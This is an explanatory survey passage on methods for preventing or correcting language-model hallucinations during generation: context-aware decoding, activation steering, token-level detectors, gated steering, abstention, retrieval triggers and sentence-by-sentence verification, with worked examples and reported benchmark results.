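When the user supplies a document, the software can compare the model's predictions with and without it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When they asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", which had been correct when the text it learned from was written. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for every token and exaggerates the difference that the source makes:

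$$z' = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{without}}$$

$z_{\text{with}}$ is a token's logit when the model has the source, $z_{\text{without}}$ is its logit when the model has only the question, and $\alpha$ is a weight the operator chooses. The table works through the World Cup question with invented logits and a weight of 0.5.

| Token | With source | Without source | Adjusted score |
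|---|---|---|---|
| "Three" (supported) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| "Two" (remembered) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.10 |

Without the adjustment, "Two" leads by 2.2 to 2.0 even though the model has the source. The source raised "Three" by 1.5 and lowered "Two" by 0.2, but this was not enough to outweigh what the model had learned in training. After the adjustment, "Three" leads, and if these were the only two tokens, its probability would rise from 45% to 66%. Any weight above about 0.12 would change the answer in this example.

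Shi and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tasks in which the source contradicts what the model has learned. In one of these tasks, NQ-Swap, the model is given a question and a document in which the answer has been replaced with a random other name. The model passes if it gives the replacement. LLaMA-30B passed 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. On news summaries, context-aware decoding also raised an automated score for factual consistency for all eight models tested.

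A model scores well on NQ-Swap by repeating a document that is false about the world. Context-aware decoding therefore helps prevent unsupported claims, but it makes the model more likely to repeat a mistake in the source. It can also lower accuracy where the model was already doing well. The larger FLAN-T5 model fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on ordinary questions with an unaltered document. Shi and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's earlier training on that dataset.

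In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) found a similar loss on newer models, Ministral-3-8B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They collected questions that each model could answer correctly on its own, then added a passage that gave no useful new information, so the answer should have stayed the same. One question asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered correctly on its own with Michael Gambon, and the passage named him too. The answer stayed right with ordinary decoding, but context-aware decoding changed it to Richard Harris, the actor who had died. Context-aware decoding adjusts the logits at every token even when the source adds nothing, and a small shift can change one token and lead to a different answer.

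Their remedy mostly switches between the model's ordinary predictions with and without the passage. If the passage barely changes the probabilities and one token is clearly the most likely without it, the software ignores the passage when choosing that token. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the passage, if one token stands out there. It contrasts the two predictions for only 1% to 2% of tokens. Accuracy over the full benchmarks was 11 to 27 points higher than with plain context-aware decoding, depending on the model. In a smaller test, a version with no contrast did about as well, so most of the benefit came from deciding when to trust the source. Later methods likewise use a contrast only when the risk is high.

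Even so, the switching method helped little with misleading passages. On 100 questions, each paired with a passage containing a plausible wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B was right 50% of the time without the passage, 29% with it, and 31% with both the passage and the method. The researchers also could not test the method on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, because outside users can't see its logits. Methods of this kind can be used by the company that runs a model, or by anyone who runs an open model, but not by a customer who only receives the text.

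### Shifting the activations

Li and colleagues intervened earlier, before the model computes any logits. Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which each move information between tokens in a different way. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions and trained one probe per head to tell them apart. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their output while the model was writing:

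$$\mathbf{a}_h' = \mathbf{a}_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_h$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $\boldsymbol{\theta}_h$ is the direction in which true answers differ from false ones. $\sigma_h$ is how widely the activations normally vary in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The software adds the same shift for every new token. This takes little computation, and finding the directions takes only a few hundred labelled examples.

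On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. This figure is hard to interpret partly because "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer. Li and colleagues found that a stronger push made answers more truthful but less helpful. They had no theory to predict the best strength, so an operator has to find it by trial and error. Ferrando and colleagues ran into the same problem when strengthening the pattern for unknown names made the model refuse to answer about a famous player.

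The method also takes its directions from TruthfulQA, which gives it an advantage on that benchmark. The gains on three other sets of questions were smaller. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so it shows little about obscure dates and names, which a model may not know.

Da Silva and colleagues give some reason to doubt that such shifts work on every model. They tested two methods on up to 36 models, one that adds a vector to the activations and one that replaces the activations with a vector. The results of both varied widely between model families and sizes. This is only indirect evidence about shifts towards truth, because those methods aim to make a model perform a task, such as giving the capital of a country.

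### Blocking numbers that the source does not contain

*Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Beccard, 2026), a thesis at TU Wien, presents LettucePrevent, a system for answers based on supplied documents. Unlike the previous methods, it checks individual words against those documents. At each step, a detector scores the most probable candidates for the next token, and the software subtracts a large penalty from the logits of those that would introduce a hallucination. Decoding then continues with the adjusted probabilities. To save time, the software can skip the check when the top candidate's probability is above a set threshold.

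The simplest detector is a fixed rule that rejects any number in digits that does not appear in the source. Suppose a report gives revenue as 2400 million in 2021 and 3100 million in 2022. If the model is about to write "3200", the rule penalizes that number and the model has to continue some other way. *LettucePrevent* (2026), an article about the project, gives the results for 942 summaries of documents from RAGTruth:

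| Model | Unsupported numbers, normal decoding | With the rule | Reduction | Extra runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 | 23 | 66% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 157 | 22 | 86% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 71 | 25 | 65% | 5.8% |

These are large reductions for a rule that needs no training and adds about half a second to each summary. However, they cover only numbers written in digits. Some models spelled out numbers in words instead, which the rule doesn't catch. When those are included, the reduction is between 52% and 65%.

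The rule should have stopped every unsupported number written in digits, but about two dozen got through on each model. The likely cause is beam search, which carried four candidate texts forward at once in these runs. The rule could make a number less likely in one candidate, but the number could still come back through another. A live product would probably not use beam search, which fits poorly with streaming, so this problem may matter less there.

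A more basic weakness is that the rule only checks whether a number appears in the source. In the revenue example, a reader may well want to know that revenue grew by 700 million, or 29%. Both figures are correct, but neither is in the source, so the rule blocks them along with invented ones. The rule also allows the model to misuse a number that is in the source. If a document says that work on the Eiffel Tower began in 1887 and that the tower opened in 1889, the model can still give 1887 as the opening year. The table would not count this error, because it covers only the numbers that the rule can catch. The rule suits tasks where the model copies figures from a document, and should stay off when the model has to calculate.

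### A trained detector in the writing loop

Most unsupported claims aren't numbers, and no simple rule can catch them. Beccard therefore trained a small neural network (68 million parameters) to score candidates of any kind.

Existing detectors were a poor fit because they evaluate a token partly by the words after it, which don't exist yet while the model is writing. They were trained on complete answers but would receive fragments that break off mid-sentence. Beccard's detector processes text only from left to right, as the writing model does, so its output for a token is the same whether or not the rest of the answer exists yet. This also makes training efficient, because a single pass over a finished answer trains the detector on every prefix in it.

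When judging text as it appeared, the new detector had an F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.36 and 0.29 for two earlier detectors. F1 combines recall, the share of hallucinations caught, with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. *LettuceDetect*, the project behind one of the earlier detectors, reports 0.79 on RAGTruth, but for the easier task of deciding whether a finished answer contains a hallucination. *LettucePrevent* calls 0.39 weak. Recall was at most 44%, so the detector missed more than half of the hallucinations, and each false alarm pushed the model away from an acceptable word.

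The next table shows what happened when this detector controlled the writing on 450 prompts. The counts are of unsupported passages.

| Model | Normal decoding | With the detector | Change | Extra runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% (not significant) | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% (not significant) | 144% |
| Llama-2 7B | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% | 742% |

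Only Llama-2 improved by more than chance could explain. The average time per text rose from about 10 seconds to about 82, and the slowest took 251 seconds, which is far too long for a reader watching the answer appear.

*LettucePrevent* attributes the difference between the models to their tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. The detector was trained on text cut up by Llama 3.1's tokenizer. Another tokenizer might split a number like "1889" differently, for example into single digits instead of "188" and "9", and the detector would then have to classify pieces it had rarely seen in training. By this explanation, the detector helped Llama-2 because Llama-2's tokens were the most similar to Llama 3.1's. But Meta replaced the tokenizer between Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the match can't be exact.

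The experiment also varied which tokens the software checked. It checked every token for Llama-2, but skipped the check when the top candidate had a probability above 99% for Qwen or above 80% for Mistral. A model can be confident and wrong, so some errors will have passed unchecked. Checking every token might not have helped Qwen and Mistral, since a preliminary search had picked these thresholds as the best for each model. A fair test of the tokenizer explanation would need the same threshold for all three models, or a detector trained separately for each tokenizer.

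Some of the detector's weakness may come from its training data. RAGTruth's annotators marked errors in finished answers, but some words become wrong only because of what follows. For example, "The company's revenue fell" could continue with "in 2021", which is false, or "short of its target", which is true. A detector trained on such labels will sometimes penalize a word that could still have led to a true sentence.

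The counts in the table are also uncertain, because they come from an auditor, a LettuceDetect model, and no person checked them. The auditor found more hallucinations in Llama-2's text than in Mistral's, the reverse of the order in RAGTruth. If it misjudges Llama-2's text, the method may not have helped Llama-2, the only model for which it seemed to work. The auditor and the new detector were also both trained on RAGTruth, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The detector could then steer a model away from phrases the auditor flags without making the text more accurate. The results for numbers are more reliable, because a program can check whether a string of digits appears in the source.

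## Intervening only when the risk is high

Steering at every token can make correct tokens wrong. For example, context-aware decoding replaced the correct actor for Dumbledore with the wrong one. A gated intervention does not change the model's probabilities until a risk signal passes a threshold.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can help. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, ten of them wrong, and constant steering repairs 30% of the wrong claims but spoils 5% of the right ones. It repairs three claims and spoils four or five, so the answer gets worse. If a gate flags 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones, and only flagged claims are steered, the same steering would repair about two claims and spoil about half a claim on average, so the answer would improve.

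Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, measured this kind of damage in image-description models, which often mention objects that are not in the picture. They tested five existing methods that compare the model's predictions with those for an altered input, much as context-aware decoding compares predictions with and without a document. They applied each method first at every token and then only when a detector signalled risk. The table gives the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, for Qwen3-VL-8B and 500 photographs. Sampling without steering gave 33.6%.

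| Method | Steering at every token | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 35.4% | 31.8% |
| M3ID | 35.8% | 30.0% |
| AVISC | 38.8% | 29.0% |
| SID | 37.4% | 31.8% |
| Self-Aug | 31.2% | 30.6% |

Four of the five methods did more harm than good when they ran all the time, but all five beat ordinary sampling when gated. Beam search without any steering reached 30.8%, so the advantage over other decoding methods is small. But on AMBER, another set of images, gating made two of the five methods worse for the same model.

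A gate determines only when the system intervenes. Once the gate triggers, the system can steer the next few words, stop and decline to answer, or pause to look something up.

### Steering a medical model away from its mistakes

The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes SingProbe-Med, which steers a medical model called AntAngelMed for short stretches. A medical answer can start out correct and then recommend the wrong dose. Checking only the question would miss this error, and checking the finished answer would catch it too late for someone reading it as it is written.

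At every token, probes produce four signals from the model's activations:

| Signal | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Eligibility ($E$) | Whether the text so far makes a medical statement that matters for the patient and that this steering is designed for |
| Global risk ($G$) | Whether the answer as a whole is heading towards a harmful conclusion |
| Future risk ($F$) | Whether a confirmable error is likely within the next 1 to 32 tokens |
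| Error boundary ($B$) | Whether the text has reached the first point at which a reader could confirm an error |

The system steers the next token if

$$E \ge \gamma_E \;\text{ and }\; \Big(G \ge \gamma_G \;\text{ or }\; \big(G \ge \gamma_C \;\text{ and }\; (F \ge \gamma_F \text{ or } B \ge \gamma_B)\big)\Big)$$

Each $\gamma$ is a threshold, and $\gamma_C$ is a lower threshold for global risk than $\gamma_G$. Eligibility is always required. A very high global risk then opens the gate by itself, while a moderate one opens it only with support from one of the two timing signals.

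Suppose a woman in late pregnancy asks about back pain. The threshold is 0.5 for $E$ and 0.6 for both $F$ and $B$, while $G$ has a main threshold of 0.8 and a lower one of 0.5. After "Back pain is common in late pregnancy", eligibility ($E$) might be 0.2, so the gate stays closed whatever the other signals are. After "For the pain you can take", eligibility might be 0.9, global risk ($G$) 0.6 and future risk ($F$) 0.7. Global risk is too low to open the gate alone, but it is above its lower threshold and future risk is above 0.6, so the gate opens before the model names a drug.

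For the steering itself, the researchers trained a second version of AntAngelMed to make medical errors. They left the original weights alone and trained only adapters, on examples of wrong doses, treatments that do not fit the condition, and drugs that are unsuitable for a particular group of patients. Skin conditions had two categories of their own. While the gate is open, the original and the error-trained version both score the next token:

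$$z' = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{error}}$$

This is the formula for context-aware decoding, with the error-trained version in place of the model without a source. The logits in the table are invented, and the weight is 2, as in one of the tested settings. Doctors generally advise against ibuprofen in late pregnancy.

| Token | Original | Error-trained | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
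| "ibuprofen" | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3 × 2.4 − 2 × 3.0 = 1.2 |
| "paracetamol" | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3 × 2.2 − 2 × 1.0 = 4.6 |

The original model scores ibuprofen slightly higher than paracetamol. The error-trained version scores it higher by a much wider margin, so subtracting that version's scores puts paracetamol first. Both versions then add the chosen token to their prefix, so they always score the same text.

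Only the original's 50 most probable tokens are eligible, which excludes the least plausible words. This limit is loose when the weight is so large, because a token with logits of −3 and −9 would score 9 and outscore both drugs if it were among the 50.

### What the medical gate caught and what it spoiled

The researchers first measured how well eligibility and global risk together identified answers with a medical error. They set thresholds on separate data to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit.

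| Ceiling on false alarms | Recall | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.7% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 32.4% | 93.9% |
| 1% | 12.0% | 96.8% |

The figures in the right-hand column are better than they would be in ordinary use. The three rows together imply that about 70% of the test answers contained an error. If only 10% did, a little more than a third of the alarms from a gate with 51.7% recall and 10% false alarms would be correct.

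The gate also often opened too late. When it opened on an answer with a confirmable error, it opened at or before the point where the error could first be confirmed in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, the error was already in the prefix, and steering could affect only the text that followed.

The next test compared final answers with and without steering. Steering made 12.6% of the wrong answers safe and about as many uncertain, so 25.0% in total no longer counted as errors. It also spoiled 1.8% of the safe answers.

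The results for all answers and for those where the gate opened imply that the gate opened on about 83% of the wrong answers and 27% of the safe ones. Both figures are far higher than the recall and false alarm rate in the table, so this test evidently used a looser gate or a different mix of answers. The 25.0% therefore doesn't show what a gate with 10% false alarms would achieve.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model errs. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, intervening would make about 13 of them safe and 12 uncertain, but would spoil about 17 of the 900 safe answers. But the gate may open less often on ordinary medical questions. It opened in only 4.7% of cases on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

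The effect on other abilities gives a clearer argument for gating:

| Benchmark | No steering | Always steering | Gated steering | Gate opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 66.7 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 0% |
| Arena-Hard-v2 (difficult user requests) | 52.1 | 46.2 | 52.1 | 0% |
| HealthBench | 88.8 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 4.7% |

Constant steering also lowered the scores for writing and for following detailed instructions, but slightly raised the score on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark. The gated system kept its mathematics score because the gate never opened on that test. This shows that the gate can recognize text outside its field, but not how much steering would damage a correct medical calculation if the gate opened by mistake.

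Gating also saves time. Unsteered answers took 37.3 seconds on average, and running both versions of the model throughout took 60.9 seconds. The researchers estimate that limiting steering to a 64-token window would reduce this to 39.2 seconds, including 1.8 seconds for the window. Monitoring would add an estimated 0.06 seconds. They added up the times for the separate parts instead of timing complete answers, so a working system could be slower.

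Steering for only a short window removed almost as many errors as letting it continue until the system released it (24.3% compared with 25.0%), but spoiled more of the safe answers (2.5% compared with 1.8%). The short version also used a stronger weight and allowed 100 candidate tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter window.

### Keeping the gate from flickering

A risk signal that changes at every token can cross a threshold many times in one sentence, so small fluctuations in the score would make the gate steer one word and leave the next alone. SingProbe-Med limits this by steering in episodes. Hu and colleagues built a more elaborate safeguard into HALMES, their gate for image descriptions.

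Their detector uses attention patterns to predict whether the model is about to name an invented object. Before an invented object, attention is more scattered and less of it goes to the user's prompt. The researchers had a model describe 5,000 photographs, located each noun, and trained a small network on the text before it. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the detector had an AUC of 0.91, with 86% recall and 13% false alarms. While the model is writing, the detector calculates its score from the most recent tokens together, which smooths out some of the noise.

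HALMES then controls the gate with two thresholds and two counters. The gate opens after the score has exceeded the upper threshold a set number of times, called the warm-up, and closes after the score has fallen below the lower threshold a set number of times, called the cool-down. When the score is between the thresholds, the gate stays as it is.

Here is an invented run with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5 and a count of two for both warm-up and cool-down:

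| Token | Risk score | Single threshold at 0.6 | Two thresholds with counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | closed | closed |
| 2 | 0.62 | open | closed |
| 3 | 0.64 | open | open |
| 4 | 0.58 | closed | open |
| 5 | 0.61 | open | open |
| 6 | 0.48 | closed | open |
| 7 | 0.46 | closed | closed |

The single threshold switches four times and the HALMES rule twice, but the HALMES rule opens and closes the gate late. If token 2 were the invented object, the gate would open too late to prevent it, so the detector has to identify the risk several tokens ahead.

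The evidence for the gap between the thresholds is weak. In a small calibration test, 41% of descriptions contained an invented object when there was no gap. With a gap of 0.10, this fell to 31%, but with gaps of 0.05 and 0.15 it rose to 45% and 46%. The 0.10 gap may have done best only because it suited that sample.

There is better evidence that the gate opens at useful moments. HALMES steered about 70% of all tokens. Two controls steered the same share, one at random and the other in a fixed cycle of seven tokens on and three off. Averaged over the five methods on 100 photographs, 32.4% of descriptions contained an invented object with HALMES, compared with 36.9% for random steering, 36.5% for the fixed cycle and 36.4% for steering every token. Steering less often therefore did not help by itself. However, steering 70% of tokens is still far from a rare intervention, and a detector trained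 on one model raised false alarms on about a third of normal passages when applied to another.

Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, also worked on image descriptions but made the threshold itself move. Their system shifts the activations in a direction associated with seeing the image. The risk $R_t$ is high when the current activations point away from that direction, and the system steers when $R_t$ exceeds

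$$\tau_t = \tau - w\,e_t\,|\tau|$$

Here $\tau$ is the normal threshold, and $e_t$ rises from 0 to 1 with the entropy at the previous token. The weight $w$ sets how far uncertainty lowers the threshold. In the main test, $\tau$ was −0.094 and $w$ was 0.5, so full uncertainty lowered the threshold to −0.141. A token with a risk of −0.12 would be steered if the entropy at the previous token was high, but not if it was low.

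The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Since a lower threshold makes steering more frequent, the researchers included a fixed threshold that steered almost exactly as often as the moving one.

| Gate | Tokens steered | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of all objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed threshold | 21.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Lower fixed threshold | 58.2% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
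| Moving threshold | 58.0% | 29.0% | 13.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from gated steering of any kind. The moving threshold adds 1.5 percentage points over the matched control, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether such a small gap is reliable. Some of the fall in the third column may also come from the descriptions getting shorter, from 96 words to 88. The method adds about 2% to the time per token.

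Alvi and colleagues don't describe a way to stop the gate from flickering, and a threshold that moves at every token could add to the problem. Their rule in effect makes the gate more sensitive in uncertain passages, while HALMES makes it slower to change.

There is no evidence for either gate from models that write without an image. HALMES relies partly on attention to the image. Attention to a supplied document might replace this, but a model answering from memory has no equivalent. Entropy can be measured in any text model, but Chakrabarti found that it halves within one token of the start of an unsupported claim. A gate that uses the previous token's entropy may therefore become sensitive just after the first wrong word.

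### Stopping and declining to answer

Steering only helps if the model has a better continuation available. If the model can't produce the correct answer, the system can stop and abstain. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. Their probe scored each token, and as soon as a score passed 0.5, the system stopped and replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know".

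Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The table shows the results for this model and the four others as answers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right, no gate | Right, gated | Wrong, no gate | Wrong, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
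| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |

The gate removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, a far larger share than steering removed in the medical test, but it also removed 46% to 71% of the right ones. The researchers say that reducing hallucinations meaningfully currently means losing about half the correct answers, which makes the method impractical where users expect help as well as accuracy.

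How bad this trade is depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer cancels out a right one, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, Llama-3.3-70B improves from −34 to about zero. That is a large gain, but declining every question would also score zero. The models in this test gave more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so the results may not carry over to current models that already abstain more often.

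Stopping is also a poor fit for long answers. Suppose an answer contains 20 correct names and dates, and the probe has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If these false alarms were independent, the chance that at least one would stop the answer would be 88%. The reader would then get only part of the answer. A system could instead leave out the doubtful detail and continue, but the SimpleQA experiment did not test this.

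### Pausing to look something up

Unlike steering or stopping, a search can supply a fact that the model never learned or learned wrongly. Early systems that combined a model with search usually retrieved documents once, before writing began. FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, retrieves documents during writing when the model is uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the model drafts the next sentence, and the system searches if any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold. The system uses the draft to form the search query.

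With a threshold of 0.6, the draft "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887" would trigger a search, because the model gives "1887" a probability of only 55%. The system could then look up when the tower opened and have the model rewrite the sentence using the documents it finds. If the model gave "1887" a probability of 95%, the draft would pass without a search. In a live product, the system would have to hold back each sentence until its draft was complete, and the reader would wait longer whenever the system ran a search.

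Later systems changed what triggers a search. DRAGIN combines token uncertainty with attention, and SeaKR uses the model's internal states. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) supports the idea that a model's uncertainty can show when a search is needed. Its system drafts a whole answer, measures the uncertainty from the token probabilities, and searches only if it is above a threshold. On two question sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the accuracy of answers given without a search fell steadily as the threshold rose and more uncertain answers were accepted.

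Deciding when to search is harder in the middle of an answer. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) argues that a trigger based on single tokens often comes only after the text has gone wrong, while searching too early or too often adds delay. Its method therefore tracks the trend in uncertainty over several tokens. But when uncertainty first rises, the system may not yet know what to search for. After "The Eiffel Tower", the missing fact could be a date, a height or an architect. In *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a trained predictor triggers the search, but the system waits for more tokens before a small model writes the query. When the predictor is less confident, the query is broader.

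These triggers still depend on signals from the model, which can be confident and wrong. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) instead uses counts from the training text. It searches if the question mentions entities that rarely appear in that text, or if a generated claim links two entities that never appear together. This could catch a confident claim that an obscure senator attended a certain college, if no training document mentions both. But it would miss a false claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, because many documents mention the tower and that year together. The method also needs counts from the training text or a close substitute, and most companies don't publish the text they train on.

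A search can also introduce errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that retrieved evidence may be irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory, so a search helps only if it removes more uncertainty than it adds. In Tao and Agrawal's test, misleading passages made Llama-3.1-8B much less accurate. A gate limits this risk by skipping searches for facts the model can already state correctly, but it can't ensure that the remaining searches return good documents.

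*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search and write reports, describes a move away from fixed probability thresholds. Self-RAG trains the model to write a special marker when it needs documents. Search-o1 prompts the model to call a search tool while it reasons. Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to teach the model when to search and what to search for. These methods let the decision to search depend on the whole task instead of one improbable word, but the operator no longer has a single threshold for balancing missed errors against unnecessary searches.

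## Correction by a separate checker working alongside the writer

A separate checker doesn't depend on the writing model's uncertainty, unlike most triggers for a search. It can look up the date in the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887" and replace the year, even if the model gave "1887" a probability of 99%. A checker can also use a search engine, a company's documents or a program that does algebra.

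Early correction systems edited finished answers. RARR (2022) searches the web for evidence about an answer and revises what the evidence doesn't support, while keeping as much of the original as it can. Chain-of-Verification (2023) has the model check its own answer without outside sources. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them separately so that the draft can't bias the results, and then writes a final version. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) argues that editing at the end comes too late to stop snowballing, and that repairs become more complex once later sentences build on an early error.

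### Checking each sentence before writing the next

EVER, short for "real-time verification and rectification", corrects each sentence before the model starts another:

1. The model writes a sentence, with or without retrieved documents in its prompt.
2. It lists the details that could be wrong, such as dates, numbers, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes/no question. One question here would be "Did the Eiffel Tower open in 1887?"
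3. The system searches for evidence, and the model labels each detail True, False or Not Enough Information.
4. If the evidence contradicts a detail, the model revises it. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the model rewrites the whole sentence, using what the search found.
5. The model checks the new sentence. If a detail still lacks support, the system marks the sentence "not sure" in a long text, or abstains if the task was a short question.

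The model then continues from the corrected text, so a later sentence about the World's Fair would build on 1889.

The same model writes, checks and revises, and only the evidence comes from outside. Kang and colleagues also tested a version in which the model answers the questions from memory, which shows how much the evidence matters. The table gives the share of individual facts in biographies of 183 people that an automatic grader found to be supported.

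| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.8% | 71.8% |
| EVER, checking from memory | 46.7% | 75.2% |
| RARR, web search after the end | 37.8% | 74.3% |
| EVER, web search after each sentence | 76.9% | 94.5% |
| Documents before writing, no correction | 79.4% | 92.7% |
| Documents before writing, plus EVER | 86.4% | 95.8% |

EVER improved Llama's score by 40 points with a web search, but by only 10 from memory. But giving the model documents before it wrote did about as well as correcting it afterwards, so the last two rows are the best measure of what correction adds. In those rows, EVER removed about a third of Llama's remaining unsupported facts and about two fifths of GPT-3.5's.

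Kang and colleagues credit EVER's large lead over RARR to checking sentence by sentence, but the two methods differ in more than when they check. EVER led Chain-of-Verification by only 72.9% to 71.4% on an older Llama model when neither used search. The grader was a version of ChatGPT with access to retrieved text, much like EVER's checker on GPT-3.5, so the two could make the same mistakes.

A claim labelled "not sure" may still be true. The researchers examined 300 details labelled Not Enough Information. In 65% of cases the evidence didn't mention the point, in 15% it required a further inference, and in 9% the claim was a matter of opinion. The other 11% were mislabelled, because the evidence did support or contradict them. On trivia questions, EVER with Google results abstained 4% of the time and answered 84.9% of the rest correctly. A model given search results and told to admit when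 it didn't know abstained more often (10%) and was right less often (81.3%).

The checks were slow. A biography by GPT-3.5 took between 115 and 196 seconds, depending on the version of EVER, compared with 211 seconds for RARR.

### A second model, or a program, as the checker

*Real-time Verification and Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) introduces Streaming-VR, a system in which a second model checks each piece of an answer as the first model writes it and corrects the errors it finds. The researchers report that this made answers more accurate on several datasets and was more efficient than earlier methods, which refine an answer only once it is complete.

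Two systems from 2026 use code for the checks. One is *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), in which a strong model turns a task's written rules into small programs in advance. While the writing model works, a copy of it reads the text so far and extracts the values that the programs need, such as the moves made in a maze. If a program finds a violation, the system discards everything written since the copy branched off, adds feedback and resumes. After five failed corrections, it outputs "No solution". Qwen3-30B's completion rate on customer-service tasks for a telecom company rose from 32% to 87%.

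*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes software that checks the equations in a model's mathematical working. The software finds each completed equation, substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. If the sides differ, it discards the few tokens that followed the equation and adds a remark saying that the line is wrong and giving the two values. The remark doesn't give the right result, so the model has to redo the step itself.

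They tested this on 2,700 problems, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Answers became 6% to 7% longer, and each check took 22 to 25 milliseconds. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems it had solved in some but not all of four other attempts, so the checks mostly helped with problems the model could already solve some of the time.

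Bhat and colleagues report no added delay on text without violations, because the copy works in parallel. Elimelech and colleagues object that such copies compete with the writer for the same graphics processors, whereas their own checks run on an ordinary processor. The difference would matter most on a busy server. Equations and formal rules are unusually easy to check, since a program needs no outside evidence to detect that two numbers differ. Neither system could verify a fact such as the opening date of the Eiffel Tower without a source to compare it with.

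### Repairing a sentence without breaking the next clause

A repair that changes only the wrong words disturbs the prose least. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) does this with a prompt. The model may correct or remove the flagged claims, but may change the rest only where the text would otherwise stop making sense. This is enough if nothing else depends on the error. The Eiffel Tower sentence needs more, because its second clause grew out of the wrong year:

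| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, two years ahead of the World's Fair for which Eiffel's company built it. |
| Replace the year | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, two years ahead of the World's Fair for which Eiffel's company built it. |
| Delete the year | The Eiffel Tower opened two years ahead of the World's Fair for which Eiffel's company built it. |
| Replace the year, discard the rest and regenerate | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, in time for the World's Fair held that year. |

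The second and third versions read smoothly but are still false, because the fair took place in 1889. In the last version, the model writes the clause again after a prefix that contains the right year, so its tendency to stay consistent with earlier text now makes an accurate clause more likely.

*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) uses regeneration for image descriptions. When the checker rejects an object, the software cuts the text back to just before that word, blocks the word and its synonyms, and lets the model write the rest again. Going back takes little computation because the software has stored its computations for the earlier text. But the model can still choose another wrong word. With the invented probabilities from the Eiffel Tower example, blocking "1887" would leave "1889" with 82% and "1890" with 18%. A checker that has found the correct year should therefore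 insert it before the model continues.

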